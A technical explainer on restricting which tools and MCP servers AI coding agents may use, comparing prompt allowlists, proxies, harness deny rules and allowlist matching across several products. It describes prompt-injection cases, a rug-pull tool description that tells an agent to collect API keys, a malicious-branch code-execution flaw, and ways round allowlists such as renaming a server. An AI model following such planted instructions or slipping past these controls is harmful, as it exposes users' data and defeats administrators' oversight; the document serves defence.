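| Gateway check at the call | The agent's credential, and the tool's name and arguments | The harness has the wrong settings | The agent can reach the tracker without the gateway |
| Tracker's own authorization | The credential and the issue concerned | Every earlier check fails | The credential permits deletion |

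No single enforcement point has all the relevant information. The model receives the developer's request, but it also receives the attacker's text. The issue tracker can identify the exact issue but has no record of what the developer wanted. A gateway handles only MCP calls, so local file edits and shell commands never reach it. For those, enforcement depends on the harness, the sandbox and any outside service the command contacts.

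### An allowlist in the prompt

The easiest restriction to write is an instruction to the model. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt or a project's `CLAUDE.md` file influence what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows it to do.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how often such an instruction fails. The experiment used 507 tools in MCP's format, modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool belonged to a domain, such as payments or analytics, and each agent had permission for one domain. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that pushed the agent towards a tool in another domain. Fifty named the forbidden operation, 50 implied it, 50 claimed special authority and 50 led up to the operation with a harmless request. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

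Each model faced the tasks under three conditions. It received every tool from both domains with no guidance, or the same tools with a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest, or only the permitted tools, because a proxy had removed the others. These are the shares of tasks in which it chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy removes forbidden tools |
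|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract says that models chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases "even when explicitly instructed not to", but those results are from the runs without guidance, so they mostly show that the tasks encouraged forbidden choices. The middle column is the better test of a prompt. With the allowlist, Llama's bad choices fell from 132 to 8, while Qwen's fell only from 97 to 74, and the gap between the two models is far too large to be chance. On requests that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen did slightly worse with the allowlist (58%) than without it (52%).

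These rates are probably higher than an ordinary agent's, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool even if they would have declined. In a second test, the models could decline, and Uppala gave them 100 requests that none of their permitted tools could satisfy. With only the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku made no call for 99% of these requests, and Llama made no call for 13%. However, Haiku also completed only 19.3% of the legitimate requests correctly, so it may have been reluctant to call tools at all.

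A stronger model might do better, and so might a different prompt, since Uppala tried only one, but neither would give an administrator a guarantee. The prompt also grows with the list. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools adds about 25,000 tokens to every request. A company that modifies its model has another reason to enforce the restriction outside it. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) notes that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist.

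### What the proxy's 0% means

In Uppala's design, each agent carries a signed token that identifies its role, and a policy file lists the domains open to that role. When the agent's software requests the available tools, the proxy returns only those in the permitted domains. Because the model can choose only from that list, the 0% follows from the design, and any other model would have scored the same.

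For that reason, the result doesn't measure how the models use the tools they keep. A payments agent can still refund the wrong customer. In the second test, Llama made a call in 71% of the impossible requests even with the proxy in place. When the right tool was unavailable, it usually called a permitted one that couldn't do the job. Qwen made a call in only 14% with the proxy, compared with 65% with just the prompt.

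The proxy never refused a permitted call, but removing tools from the list helped one model and hurt the other. Llama's success rate on legitimate requests rose from 77.9% with the prompt to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%.

Uppala reports that the proxy adds less than 2 milliseconds per request. This is true of the median request, at 1.5 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took more than 4.4. The measurements come from a single machine and cover only requests for the tool list. Even several times that delay would hardly matter next to a model's response, which typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds.

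The proxy also relies on its inputs being genuine. If an attacker steals the key that signs the tokens or tampers with the tool registry, the filter will correctly apply the policy to false information. Uppala's design also doesn't prevent an agent from handing the job to a second agent with wider permissions.

### Why hide a tool and also refuse the call?

MCP uses separate messages to list tools and to call them, so removing a tool from the list doesn't necessarily block calls to it. The model may have seen `delete_issue` earlier in the session, before an administrator removed it. The hostile complaint may mention the tool by name, or the model may guess the name from `read_issue`. Another program on the developer's machine may call the server without asking for the list. Uppala's proxy therefore checks the agent's role again when a call arrives. The experiment didn't test this second check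 separately.

If a blocked tool is still visible, the model tries it because it seems right for the job, and gets an error. Some agents respond to errors by trying something more powerful. Hiding the tool avoids this by preventing the failed call.

A developer can hide a whole tool from the model, but not just some uses of it. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a rule for certain uses, such as shell commands that start with `rm`, leaves the tool visible and refuses matching calls. Anthropic warns that a rule for a shell command may miss the same program when the model invokes it in another form, so the rule isn't a security boundary.

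Claude Code skips any rule in a settings file that restricts an MCP tool by its arguments, and reports the rule as invalid. The developer has to pass such a rule on the command line instead. An administrator who tried to block only certain `execute_sql` queries through the settings file would therefore get no protection from that rule.

### Errors at installation

Madatha's Rel(AI)Build, the system with five role tiers, blocks the installation of any agent whose definition lists a tool outside its tier. Ordinary code performs the check, so a prompt can't change the result. Because the check happens at installation, the developer learns of the mistake before the agent runs.

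A check like this can only examine what the definition declares, and most definitions declare nothing. Madatha surveyed 10,008 public repositories and found 6,145 configuration files for AI agents, of which 31 (0.5%) set explicit permissions, compared with 33% of the workflow files for GitHub's automated builds. The software that searched for permissions was unreliable, so the exact figure means little, but the gap is very wide.

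The definition can also change after installation. Rel(AI)Build records what it installed and stamps the record with a key, but any program running under the same user account, including an agent with an unconfined shell, can read the key and forge the stamp. Madatha intends the stamp to catch accidents such as a bad merge. Companies that need protection against forgery would have to sign the record with a key kept elsewhere.

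Rel(AI)Build then translates each definition into the formats of seven coding tools. It translated all 237 definitions in its registry without format errors. Madatha hasn't yet tested whether each tool reads the same permissions that the original definition specified, and doesn't assume that every tool enforces them.

### Do harnesses enforce the permissions they receive?

According to Madatha, Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce an agent definition's permissions while the agent runs. Madatha rates Claude Code's enforcement as the most explicit, because it reads an agent's tool list when a session starts and rejects calls to anything else. Cursor limits tools indirectly, through rules for particular files and its MCP settings, and Rel(AI)Build adds a hook (a script that the harness runs at a set point) to stop dangerous shell commands.

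Anthropic's documentation supports the entry for Claude Code. The entry for Codex, which reads "None", is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. In June 2026, the month of Madatha's paper, the reference already listed these controls:

- an allowlist and a denylist of tools for each MCP server
- an approval setting for each MCP tool
- three sandbox levels for shell commands, from read-only to full access
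- hooks that run before a tool call
- a separate configuration file for each agent role.

A sample configuration that OpenAI published by September still has the approval policies and sandbox levels.

The two documents probably disagree because they describe different files. Madatha lists `AGENTS.md` as Codex's configuration file, but that file contains instructions for the model. A tier written there is only a prompt, with the weaknesses that Uppala measured. If Rel(AI)Build wrote the same tier to Codex's `config.toml`, the harness could enforce it. Madatha's finding is therefore a good warning about where to put a tier, but it understates what Codex can do. For Cursor, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro, a company should follow Madatha's advice and check how its version behaves.

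Even a file that the harness enforces may not always load. OpenAI's *Config basics* explains that Codex ignores a project's own settings, hooks and rules if the user marks the project as untrusted. This protects the user from a hostile repository, but it also disables any tier stored only in the project. The user's and the system's settings still apply, so a tier belongs there or in the requirements that an administrator deploys. Those requirements can forbid the loosest approval and sandbox settings and, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, limit Codex to approved MCP servers.

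Whether Claude Code's deny rules hold also depends on who deployed them. Anthropic specifies that they hold even when a hook has approved the call. But a type of extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the user hasn't signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. With managed settings, the refusal stands by default. A developer who copies a company's deny rules onto a personal machine may therefore get weaker protection.

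### A restriction that exists only in the orchestrator

In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) describes a mistake that would be easy to repeat with a coding agent. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building business agents. For a conference demonstration, Gomez built an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work to others) and three specialists, all connected to one MCP server with eight tools. The sales agent could use four of the tools, and the finance and inventory agents could use two each.

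Copilot Studio enforced this division. The finance agent couldn't call `get_inventory`, even after a prompt injection, because the tool wasn't in its list. In November 2026 Gomez looked for a matching check in the server's code and found no authentication, and the connector had no credential to send. Anyone with the web address could use all eight tools while the demonstration was online, because its tunnel allowed anonymous access.

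Gomez, who wrote the server, doesn't blame Copilot Studio, which worked as documented. The mistake was treating a list of tools as if it controlled access to the data. The list limited what the three agents could request but had no effect on any other caller. A coding agent with a shell and network access adds a further risk because it can call the server directly, where the list doesn't apply.

To fix this, Gomez suggests Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, which can set each role's access down to individual database fields and applies those rules to every tool. Gomez hadn't yet rebuilt the demonstration this way. The new server's standard tools are generic, so an agent allowed to use `read_records` can read every table the server exposes unless someone also writes the role rules. Tool names also give little control in Microsoft's server for managing Copilot Studio. Gomez found in a second article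 that it offers nine tools before the user signs in and 14 afterwards, and that one tool name covers both listing and deleting.

### The service has the last word

If the web shop's agent gets the tracker's key and sends the deletion from its shell, the call reaches the tracker without passing through the tool list, the harness's MCP rules or the gateway. The tracker still rejects the call if the key doesn't permit deletion, whichever program sent it. A tier that must hold against a hijacked agent with a shell therefore needs its own narrow credential.

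Agility CMS, a system for managing website content, has each user sign in separately, and its MCP server requires confirmation before it publishes or deletes anything. This check is on the server, so it doesn't depend on the client's settings.

WunderGraph, which sells software that combines a company's data services, had to add per-tool access limits after launching its MCP server. Soormally reports in *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema* that the company's first server gave every connected agent every tool, so a read-only analytics assistant had the same tools as an administrator's agent. The server now identifies which data fields a tool accesses and requires the matching scopes. The company had already written those requirements for human users, so it doesn't have to maintain a second list for agents.

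If an agent lacks a scope, it can obtain it in the same session without human involvement. This is convenient for legitimate work, but it moves the access decision to the authorization server. If that server grants any scope the user could have, a hijacked agent can request the missing one and repeat the call.

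## How does an allowlist decide which MCP servers may run?

A narrow credential limits what an agent can do in the issue tracker, but it doesn't restrict a local server, whose code runs as soon as the harness launches it. The harness therefore has to check each server against the company's allowlist before launching it.

Claude Code has no allowlist by default. According to *Control MCP server access for your organization*, Anthropic reviews connectors before adding them to its directory but doesn't audit the security of any MCP server. An administrator can set an allowlist, a denylist or both. These lists only filter servers that a developer, a plugin or the organization has added.

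### The procedure in Claude Code

Claude Code runs its check before it loads a server, and again when a user reconnects a server or turns a disabled one back on. As an algorithm, the check looks like this:

```
1. If the app that started the session runs the server
   inside its own process: load the server.

2. Merge the lists.
   deny  = all denylists, combined
   allow = the administrator's allowlist, if the managed-only lock is on;
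           otherwise all allowlists, combined

3. If the server matches any entry in deny: block it.

4. If the server is built in or the organization's own: load it.

5. If nobody has set an allowlist: load the server.

6. Remote server:
     if allow contains a URL entry: load only on a URL match
     otherwise:                     load only on a name match
   Local server:
     if allow contains a command entry: load only on a command match
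     otherwise:                         load only on a name match
```

Nothing overrides a match in step 3, so a server on both lists stays blocked.

Because of the exemptions in steps 1 and 4, some servers can run without being on the allowlist. The VS Code extension's own server is exempt from every check. Built-in servers are exempt only from the allowlist, and one of them, Claude in Chrome, lets the agent work in a browser. Anthropic also exempts the servers that a Claude Tag session uses to read and answer a Slack thread. All of these servers come from Anthropic or the app that started the session, so the exemptions don't let in servers from unknown sources. But an administrator who doesn't want the agent in a browser has to put `claude-in-chrome` on the denylist, because leaving it off the allowlist doesn't block it.

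### URLs, commands and names

Each entry on either list identifies a server in one of three ways.

**A URL entry** covers remote servers and can contain asterisks. `https://tracker.shop.example/*` matches every path on that host, and `https://*.shop.example/*` matches every subdomain. Matching ignores case in the hostname but not in the path.

A pattern with a full hostname and no port covers only the default port, which is 443 for HTTPS. If the hostname contains an asterisk, the pattern covers every port. Port mistakes matter most on a denylist, where they can go unnoticed. For example, an entry for `https://staging.example.com/*` doesn't block a server on port 8443 of that host, but `https://staging.example.com:*/*` blocks HTTPS servers on all its ports.

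**A command entry** covers local servers. It holds the command and its arguments, and Claude Code requires every argument to match, in order, so an entry for `npx -y shop-docs` (`npx` runs packages from npm) doesn't match `npx shop-docs`. The comparison ignores environment variables and the code that the command starts.

URL and command entries can include variables such as `${HOME}`, which Claude Code replaces with their values before comparing entries. For a policy entry, it takes the values from its startup environment and from managed settings (configuration that an administrator deploys and users can't override). Settings in an untrusted repository therefore can't change what an allowlist entry means. Variables set in the developer's shell still can, so Anthropic recommends literal URLs and commands for any entry a company relies on.

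**A name entry** matches the label the user gave the server. Anthropic warns that name entries aren't a security control, since a user can call any server `github`.

Command entries override name entries only for local servers, and URL entries override them only for remote servers. Suppose an allowlist contains the name `github` and one command. A local server called `github` must match the command, but a remote server called `github` can load from any address because the list contains no URL entry. An administrator who adds command entries to an old list of names may believe that names no longer count, even though the list still admits every remote server with a listed name.

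### Five servers and one policy

Suppose the web shop's administrator deploys this policy:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://tracker.shop.example/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "shop-docs"] }
  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverName": "old-tracker" }
  ]
}
```

The first line is the managed-only lock. The policy allows one remote host and one local command, and blocks any server called `old-tracker`. Five developers each add a server:

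| Name | URL or command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tracker` | `https://tracker.shop.example/mcp` | Loads | The URL matches |
| `tracker` | `https://tools.other.example/mcp` | Blocked | No URL entry matches |
| `docs` | `npx -y shop-docs --verbose` | Blocked | The extra flag breaks the match |
| `docs` | `npx -y shop-docs` | Loads | The command matches exactly |
| `old-tracker` | `https://tracker.shop.example/mcp` | Blocked | The name is on the denylist |

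The second server would stay blocked even if the administrator had also allowed the name `tracker`, because the list contains a URL entry.

The third result is strict because Claude Code can't determine what a flag does. `--verbose` is probably harmless, but another flag might give a server write access or point it to a different folder. The administrator therefore has to add an entry for every variant that developers need.

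The fifth developer can get around the block by renaming the server to `tracker`, which makes the situation the same as the first case. If the company wants to retire an old tracker, it should deny that tracker's URL.

### Whose list counts?

Claude Code combines the allowlists from the administrator's, user's and project's settings unless the administrator turns on the lock. If the company allows the tracker and the documentation server, and a developer's own settings allow a database server, the developer can use all three. Anthropic calls this a soft allowlist. It guides developers who want to stay within the company's choices, but anyone can extend it by editing a file.

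When the lock is on, Claude Code ignores the user's and the project's allowlists. It still combines denylists from every source, so developers can always block a server for themselves. A similarly named lock, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, applies only to permission rules, so users can still add servers to the MCP allowlist.

A company may also manage settings through several sources, such as a file on each machine and settings sent from a server. Since version 2.1.273, Claude Code applies the lock if any source sets it, and uses the allowlist from the highest-ranked source that has one. A central policy that doesn't mention MCP therefore no longer cancels a lockdown set in the machine's file.

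If the allowlist is not set, Claude Code loads every server that passes the denylist. If the allowlist is set but empty, Claude Code loads only exempt servers. A missing or empty denylist blocks nothing.

### Filtering servers or deploying them

An administrator can also define the servers directly in a file called `managed-mcp.json`. Every user of the machine then gets the servers in that file and can't add others, even through a plugin or the command line. A file with no servers disables MCP almost entirely.

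This avoids most of the matching problem, because the administrator writes each server's full definition, including its environment variables, instead of a pattern that a developer's definition has to fit. It is less flexible, though, because the company has to deploy a different file to each group if the web shop's designers need a server that its database team should not have. With a filter, the company can publish one approved catalogue and let people add what they need. Claude Code has no built-in catalogue, so Anthropic suggests an internal wiki or a managed plugin marketplace.

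A third option, `managedMcpServers`, gives every user a set of remote servers and lets them keep their own. Its entries must use HTTPS addresses and can't contain a command, so this setting can't start a program on a user's machine.

The fixed set has limits too:

- **Connectors in the desktop app.** `managed-mcp.json` doesn't reach the connectors that Claude's desktop app delivers to its local and SSH sessions. An administrator has to manage those in the organization's settings on claude.ai.
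- **Secrets.** Any user of the machine can read the file, so it shouldn't contain keys.
- **The allowlist.** The organization's own servers normally skip the allowlist. Claude Code still checks an entry in `managed-mcp.json` that uses variables outside its environment block, because part of its definition comes from the user's machine.

The last exemption began with version 2.1.259. Earlier versions of Claude Code also checked the fixed set against the allowlist, and some administrators may have used the allowlist to block a few of their own servers. After the update, those servers could start without any notice. To keep blocking them, companies have to add them to the denylist.

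### How other products decide

GitHub made its enterprise lists for Copilot generally available in August 2026. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* uses the same keys as Claude Code, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`, and the same three kinds of entry. The main difference is how the lists combine. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* requires a server to pass the allowlist of every source that has one. If one source allows the tracker and the documentation server, and another the tracker and a database, Copilot runs only the tracker. Claude Code without its lock would run all three. An extra source can therefore only narrow what Copilot runs, unless the enterprise marks its list as overridable and lets teams define their own.

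According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot converts hostnames to lower case and decodes encoded characters before comparing URLs, so that someone can't evade a rule by spelling a host differently. It also stops an asterisk in the hostname from matching text in the path.

Deny rules don't apply to Copilot's built-in GitHub server, and an empty allowlist doesn't block built-in default servers. Invariant Labs used GitHub's server to get private data into a public repository, so a company worried about this has to limit the server's access in some other way. When Copilot runs in the cloud, the lists cover servers from user and repository settings but not those that a repository defines in a custom agent profile. GitHub suggests using the firewall to block the domains that such servers need to start.

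GitHub's older method restricts users to the servers in a registry, a catalogue the company hosts. According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, this method checks only a server's name or ID, and a user can bypass it by editing a configuration file. In VS Code, the allowlist has taken precedence over the registry since version 1.145, according to *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. A server in the registry stays blocked if it isn't on the allowlist, and an allowlisted server can run even if the registry doesn't include it. VS Code also checks commands and URLs again after filling in any variables.

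An allowlist applies only to the harness that enforces it. VS Code can also run sessions with the Claude and Codex harnesses, which can't enforce Copilot's lists, so VS Code disables both by default when a company has managed settings for Copilot. Administrators can make an exception, but sessions in those harnesses then run without Copilot's MCP controls. A company that permits several coding agents needs a separate list for each.

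#### Docker

Docker runs agents in sandboxes and connects them to MCP servers through a gateway. Docker's *MCP access policies* describes two kinds of rules, `permit` and `forbid`. When enforcement is active for a user, the gateway blocks anything that a `permit` doesn't cover, and a `forbid` overrides any `permit`.

The gateway checks these rules when a developer registers a server and again when an agent uses it. A registration rule can require both a name and an address, so a developer cannot register a different server under the approved name or the approved server under a different name. A company can also forbid all servers that would run on the developer's own machine, outside the sandbox, without listing each one.

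Checking registration and use separately makes it easier to miss some access when withdrawing it. A new ban on registration doesn't remove existing registrations, and the rules for use match the registered name. Suppose a company permits everything it hasn't forbidden, and developers have registered the tracker as both `tracker` and `issues`. If the company forbids new registrations and the use of `tracker`, developers can still use `issues`.

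#### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives each client a key and can limit the servers that the key reaches. According to LiteLLM's *MCP Permission Management*, administrators can set lists for the key, the team, the end user, the agent, the internal user and the organization. The gateway generally allows only the servers that appear in every list that applies. The exception is an access group attached to a key, which adds servers:

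1. A team may use the tracker, the documentation server and the database. One of its keys lists the tracker and the database, so the result is those two.
2. The key belongs to an access group with a deployment server, which brings the total to three.
3. The organization's list contains the tracker, the documentation server and the database. The gateway removes the deployment server, leaving the tracker and the database.

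In LiteLLM, if no level has a list, the key can access every server. A key with an empty list inherits its team's servers, so its access grows whenever someone adds a server for the team. LiteLLM recommends a setting that gives such a key no servers until someone grants them explicitly, and is considering making this the default.

#### Cline, Codex CLI and Cursor

Cline, a coding agent that runs in VS Code, has one of the weakest allowlists. It covers only local servers and checks only the server's name in the user's configuration. In the web shop's example, Cline would accept the documentation server with any extra flags, or any other program with the same name. Users can also add remote servers unless the company disables this with a separate setting. An empty list means no restriction, the opposite of what it means in Claude Code and Copilot, so an administrator who copies an empty list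 from one of those products would open Cline to every local server.

According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex CLI enables an MCP server only if both its name and its identity match an approved entry, and an empty list disables all servers. The identity is a URL for a remote server and a command for a local one. OpenAI's example for a local server gives the command without arguments. If Codex ignores the arguments, an entry for `npx` would approve almost any npm package configured under the approved name. Companies should test this before relying on such an entry.

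Cursor's *Model and Integration Management* describes looser matching than Claude Code's. Cursor joins a local server's command and arguments into one string and compares it with the allowlist entry, which can contain asterisks anywhere as wildcards. Cursor suggests starting an entry with an asterisk because the path to `npx` can differ between machines. An asterisk at the end accepts any extra flags, and `*npx -y @acme/*` accepts every package that Acme publishes under `@acme`. Developers will have fewer legitimate servers blocked than in Claude Code, but the administrator approves much more with each entry.

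Each allowlist entry in Cursor can also limit a server's tools and, for a local server, its network access. An empty tools field allows all the server's tools. Cursor's documentation also uses "MCP allowlist" for a list of tools that run automatically, and doesn't clearly distinguish the two lists.

#### The products compared

| Product | Default without a list | Matching key | Several lists | Who can override the administrator |
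|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | All servers | URL, exact command or name | Allowlists combine unless locked; denylists always combine | Users, unless the lock is on |
| Copilot (GitHub) | All servers | URL, exact command or name | A server must pass every allowlist; any denylist blocks it | Teams, if the enterprise lets them |
| Docker gateway | None if enforcement is active, otherwise all | Name, address or type at registration; name at use | Any `forbid` overrides every `permit` | Nobody, while enforcement is active |
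| LiteLLM | All servers | The gateway's own server entry | Intersection, plus the key's access groups | Nobody, but a key's access group can exceed the team's list |
| Cline | All servers | Name, for local servers only | The organization's list takes precedence | Users can add remote servers unless a switch blocks them |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | All servers | Name and URL, or name and command | The first administrative source with a list wins | Nobody, if the list loads |
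| Cursor | All servers | URL or command, with asterisks | The higher source replaces the lower | Nobody below the team's administrators |

Every product except Docker's gateway allows any MCP server by default. Docker's gateway blocks servers by default only for users with active enforcement, and it permits all MCP activity for everyone else.

### If the list doesn't arrive

An allowlist on a company's server has no effect until the harness has a copy. When a user on a business plan signs in, Codex looks for a valid copy of the company's rules on the machine and, if there isn't one, tries to download them. According to OpenAI, if the download fails, Codex continues without those rules. On a new laptop with a poor connection, the web shop's allowlist might therefore not apply. Rules in a system file or a device profile don't depend on the download, so a company that needs its allowlist to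 apply reliably should put it there.

Copilot is stricter about faulty lists and blocks a server if the policy is malformed or Copilot can't verify it. But Copilot CLI and the Copilot app normally keep a downloaded policy for an hour and can fall back on an older copy when a download fails. GitHub offers a setting that requires a fresh download at startup. With this setting on, VS Code blocks Copilot's features until the download succeeds, so developers can't start work with Copilot offline. The setting applies from the first startup only if it also comes from a file or a device profile.

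### What users see

In Claude Code, a developer who tries to add a blocked server gets an error message that shows whether the server is on the denylist or missing from the allowlist. A server that the developer added before the company introduced the rule disappears from the server list without warning, so the developer may spend a while checking its address and password before thinking of company policy. If the block takes effect during a session, the developer gets an explanation only after trying to reconnect.

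With a fixed set of servers, Claude Code exits with an error at startup if a developer on a managed workstation passes an extra server on the command line. In a cloud session on a machine with the same file, it starts without the extra server and records which one it left out only in a log.

When OpenAI added the allowlist to Codex, it chose to mark unapproved servers as disabled rather than raise an error. OpenAI's *Restrict MCP servers from requirements.toml* explains that an error would let one unapproved server keep Codex from starting. At first, Codex didn't show why a server was disabled, but the developer who made the change planned to add the reason later.

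Docker's gateway leaves forbidden servers and tools visible and blocks them only when the agent tries to use them, while LiteLLM returns only the tools that the key permits.

Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users which servers they are about to block. Claude Code can export usage records that include server and tool names, so a company can find out which servers its developers depend on before it writes the allowlist.

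## How can an approved server be kept the same server?

An approval covers a server as it was when approved, but the allowlist stores only an identifier, such as a name, a URL or a command. If a company had approved `postmark-mcp` by a start command with no version number, the harness would have kept starting the server after its developer added the hidden recipient, because the command was still the same.

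An approved server can change while its identifier stays the same. A user can give the approved name to a different program, a package's author can publish a new version, and the operator of a remote server can replace its code without telling anyone. A server can also rewrite its tool descriptions during a session. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather server that does this after the third call to its forecast tool, in an attack researchers call a rug pull. The new description tells the agent to read a system configuration file and collect API keys.

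### What does each identifier prove?

| Identifier | What a match establishes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Name chosen by the user | Somebody typed the approved label | Everything |
| URL | The harness reached the approved address | The code and tools at that address |
| Command line | The harness started the approved command with the approved arguments | The code, its dependencies and its environment variables |
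| Pinned package version | The harness requested the approved release | Dependencies, and anything the code downloads later |
| Content hash | The files are identical to the ones somebody reviewed | Files that the hash doesn't cover |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of a certain key signed the file or statement | Whatever the key holder signs next |

**Names** are the weakest way to identify a server, and Anthropic doesn't regard them as a security control. The names of claude.ai connectors can also change on Anthropic's side, so a denylist entry may stop matching even though nobody at the customer's company has edited anything.

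Claude Code checks **commands** more strictly, but it ignores their environment variables when it does. Anthropic points out that some of these variables change what Node.js, which runs JavaScript servers, loads at startup, so an approved `node server.js` can run code that nobody approved. Editing `server.js` can also do this. Defining the server in `managed-mcp.json` prevents changes to the variables but doesn't protect `server.js`.

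**A version number** in the allowlist entry closes part of this gap. npm doesn't let an author reuse a version number for different code, so an entry for `npx -y postmark-mcp@1.0.15` would have kept out version 1.0.16. The package's dependencies can still change unless its author has pinned them too. Somebody also has to update the entry for every release, including those that fix security flaws.

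**A hash**, a short value computed from a file's contents, detects every change to the file, harmless or not. It works only for local servers, because a developer has no copy of a remote server's code. For a remote server, the harness can at least check whether the tool descriptions have changed, as SafeHarness does by signing them.

**A signature** is easier to maintain, because a publisher can sign each new version with the same key. But the developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the malicious version as easily as the earlier ones.

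### Does trust in a repository cover its next branch?

Claude Code asks the developer to trust a repository's folder before it uses the server definitions inside. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (August 2026) describes what can happen when those definitions change later. A maintainer trusts their own project and, months afterwards, switches to a contributor's branch to review it. The branch contains a new server definition. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, it runs the definition's command with the maintainer's permissions before they type anything. According to Immersive Labs, the command runs even if the maintainer hasn't signed in.

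Anthropic replied that Claude Code was working as designed. Trust in a folder covers the repository's configuration and anything the developer later checks out into it, including other branches. The trust prompt's threat model therefore excludes a malicious branch in a trusted repository. Anthropic compared this to Workspace Trust in VS Code, which doesn't ask again when a folder's contents change.

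Claude Code also normally doesn't start a project's servers until the user approves them, but Immersive Labs reports that no prompt appeared and doesn't discuss this check. There are at least two ways to bypass the check. A setting in the repository can approve all of the project's servers, and according to Anthropic, Claude Code applies that setting once the user trusts the folder. A report by felixbillieres found that Claude Code remembered an approved server by its name alone, so a new command under the old name started without a prompt.

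The problem isn't limited to Claude Code. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes the same behaviour in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Mindgard, a security company, reported it to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, and all three declined to treat it as a bug. They disagree with Mindgard on three main points:

- **What the user agreed to.** Mindgard argues that people trust what is in the folder when they click, while the vendors read that click as consent to every later commit, including commits by people who haven't joined the project yet. Anthropic has already had to reword its prompt once. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, the old wording didn't make clear that Claude Code could then run files in the folder without further confirmation.
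- **Whether code review is enough.** Anthropic expects teams to catch malicious changes in review. Mindgard replies that a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a configuration file. In Immersive Labs' example, the maintainer had opened the branch in order to review it, so the command ran before the review could catch it.
- **Whether another prompt would help.** OpenAI's reviewer warned of approval fatigue. Mindgard expects few extra prompts because these files rarely change, but gives no measurements.

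The comparison with VS Code only partly supports Anthropic. According to documentation that Mindgard quotes, VS Code requires users to confirm that they trust an MCP server whenever its configuration changes. Cursor had a similar flaw in 2025, when it tied approval to a server's name. Mindgard reports that Cursor released a patch 13 days after disclosure.

Immersive Labs and Mindgard both propose that the harness store a hash of the configuration files when the user trusts the folder, and ask again if a file has changed. Mindgard would also hash the scripts that those files refer to, so that an edit to `server.js` wouldn't go unnoticed, and show the user what changed and who changed it. Immersive Labs concedes that some users would click through the new prompt. That seems likely, given how often Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

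A company can lock its allowlist and list exact commands now, without waiting for this fix or relying on its developers to read another prompt. Claude Code will then block a changed command, even in a trusted repository, but it won't block a changed script if the command stays the same.

### The flaw that Anthropic did fix

Claude Code Action runs Claude Code automatically on pull requests in GitHub. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) explains that the action checked out a pull request's branch, read the server definitions there and enabled all of them. Anybody who could open a pull request could therefore get their own code onto the machine that ran the action and steal the workflow's keys, provided a privileged user or an automatic trigger started the action. The advisory rates the flaw, CVE-2026-47751, medium severity (5.3 out of 10).

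NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the fix. From version 1.0.74 on, the action restores the server definitions and Claude Code's settings folder from the base branch, which the pull request would merge into. A contributor can still propose a new server, but the action won't start it until a maintainer merges the change. The same rule could in principle protect the maintainer in Immersive Labs' example without an extra prompt.

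Pinning can also delay security fixes. Projects that used the moving `v1` tag received the fix automatically, while those that had pinned a vulnerable version stayed exposed until somebody updated the pin.

### Signing a statement about a server

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that organizations vouch for servers with a signed document. The idea came about because Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without giving the model every tool on it.

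A server publishes the document at a fixed path on its own site. The signed fields include the server's identity, publisher and version, its clearance (the most sensitive level of data it may handle), and optionally the hosts it may run on. They don't include a list of tools or a hash of the code.

The host application checks the document against its trust root, a list of public keys and the clearance levels that each key may vouch for. In the stricter edition of Enclawed, the software locks this list at startup. The checks run in order, and the first failure counts as a refusal:

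1. The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It contains a signature and the ID of the signing key.
3. The key is in the trust root.
4. The key hasn't expired.
5. The key may vouch for the clearance that the document claims.
6. The signature matches the document.
7. The clearance is high enough for the connection.
8. The server's host is on the signed list, if the document has one.

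For the seventh check, each clearance level has a numerical rank, and the server passes if

rank(server's clearance) ≥ rank(required clearance)

On the default scale, for example, INTERNAL has rank 1 and CONFIDENTIAL has rank 2, so a server with INTERNAL clearance can't take part in work that requires CONFIDENTIAL clearance.

The list of hosts is optional, but without it a different server could publish a copy of the document and pass the other seven checks. The host application would still not use that server unless somebody had registered its address.

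Even after a registered server passes these checks, the agent can call only the tools on a closed list that the host application keeps for that server. The host blocks calls to any other tool before it sends anything over the network. If a malicious email causes the model to call `delete_everything`, the call fails even if Google's server offers that tool.

When a server fails a check, the stricter of Enclawed's two editions blocks it, while the open edition records a warning and lets the host application decide whether to continue.

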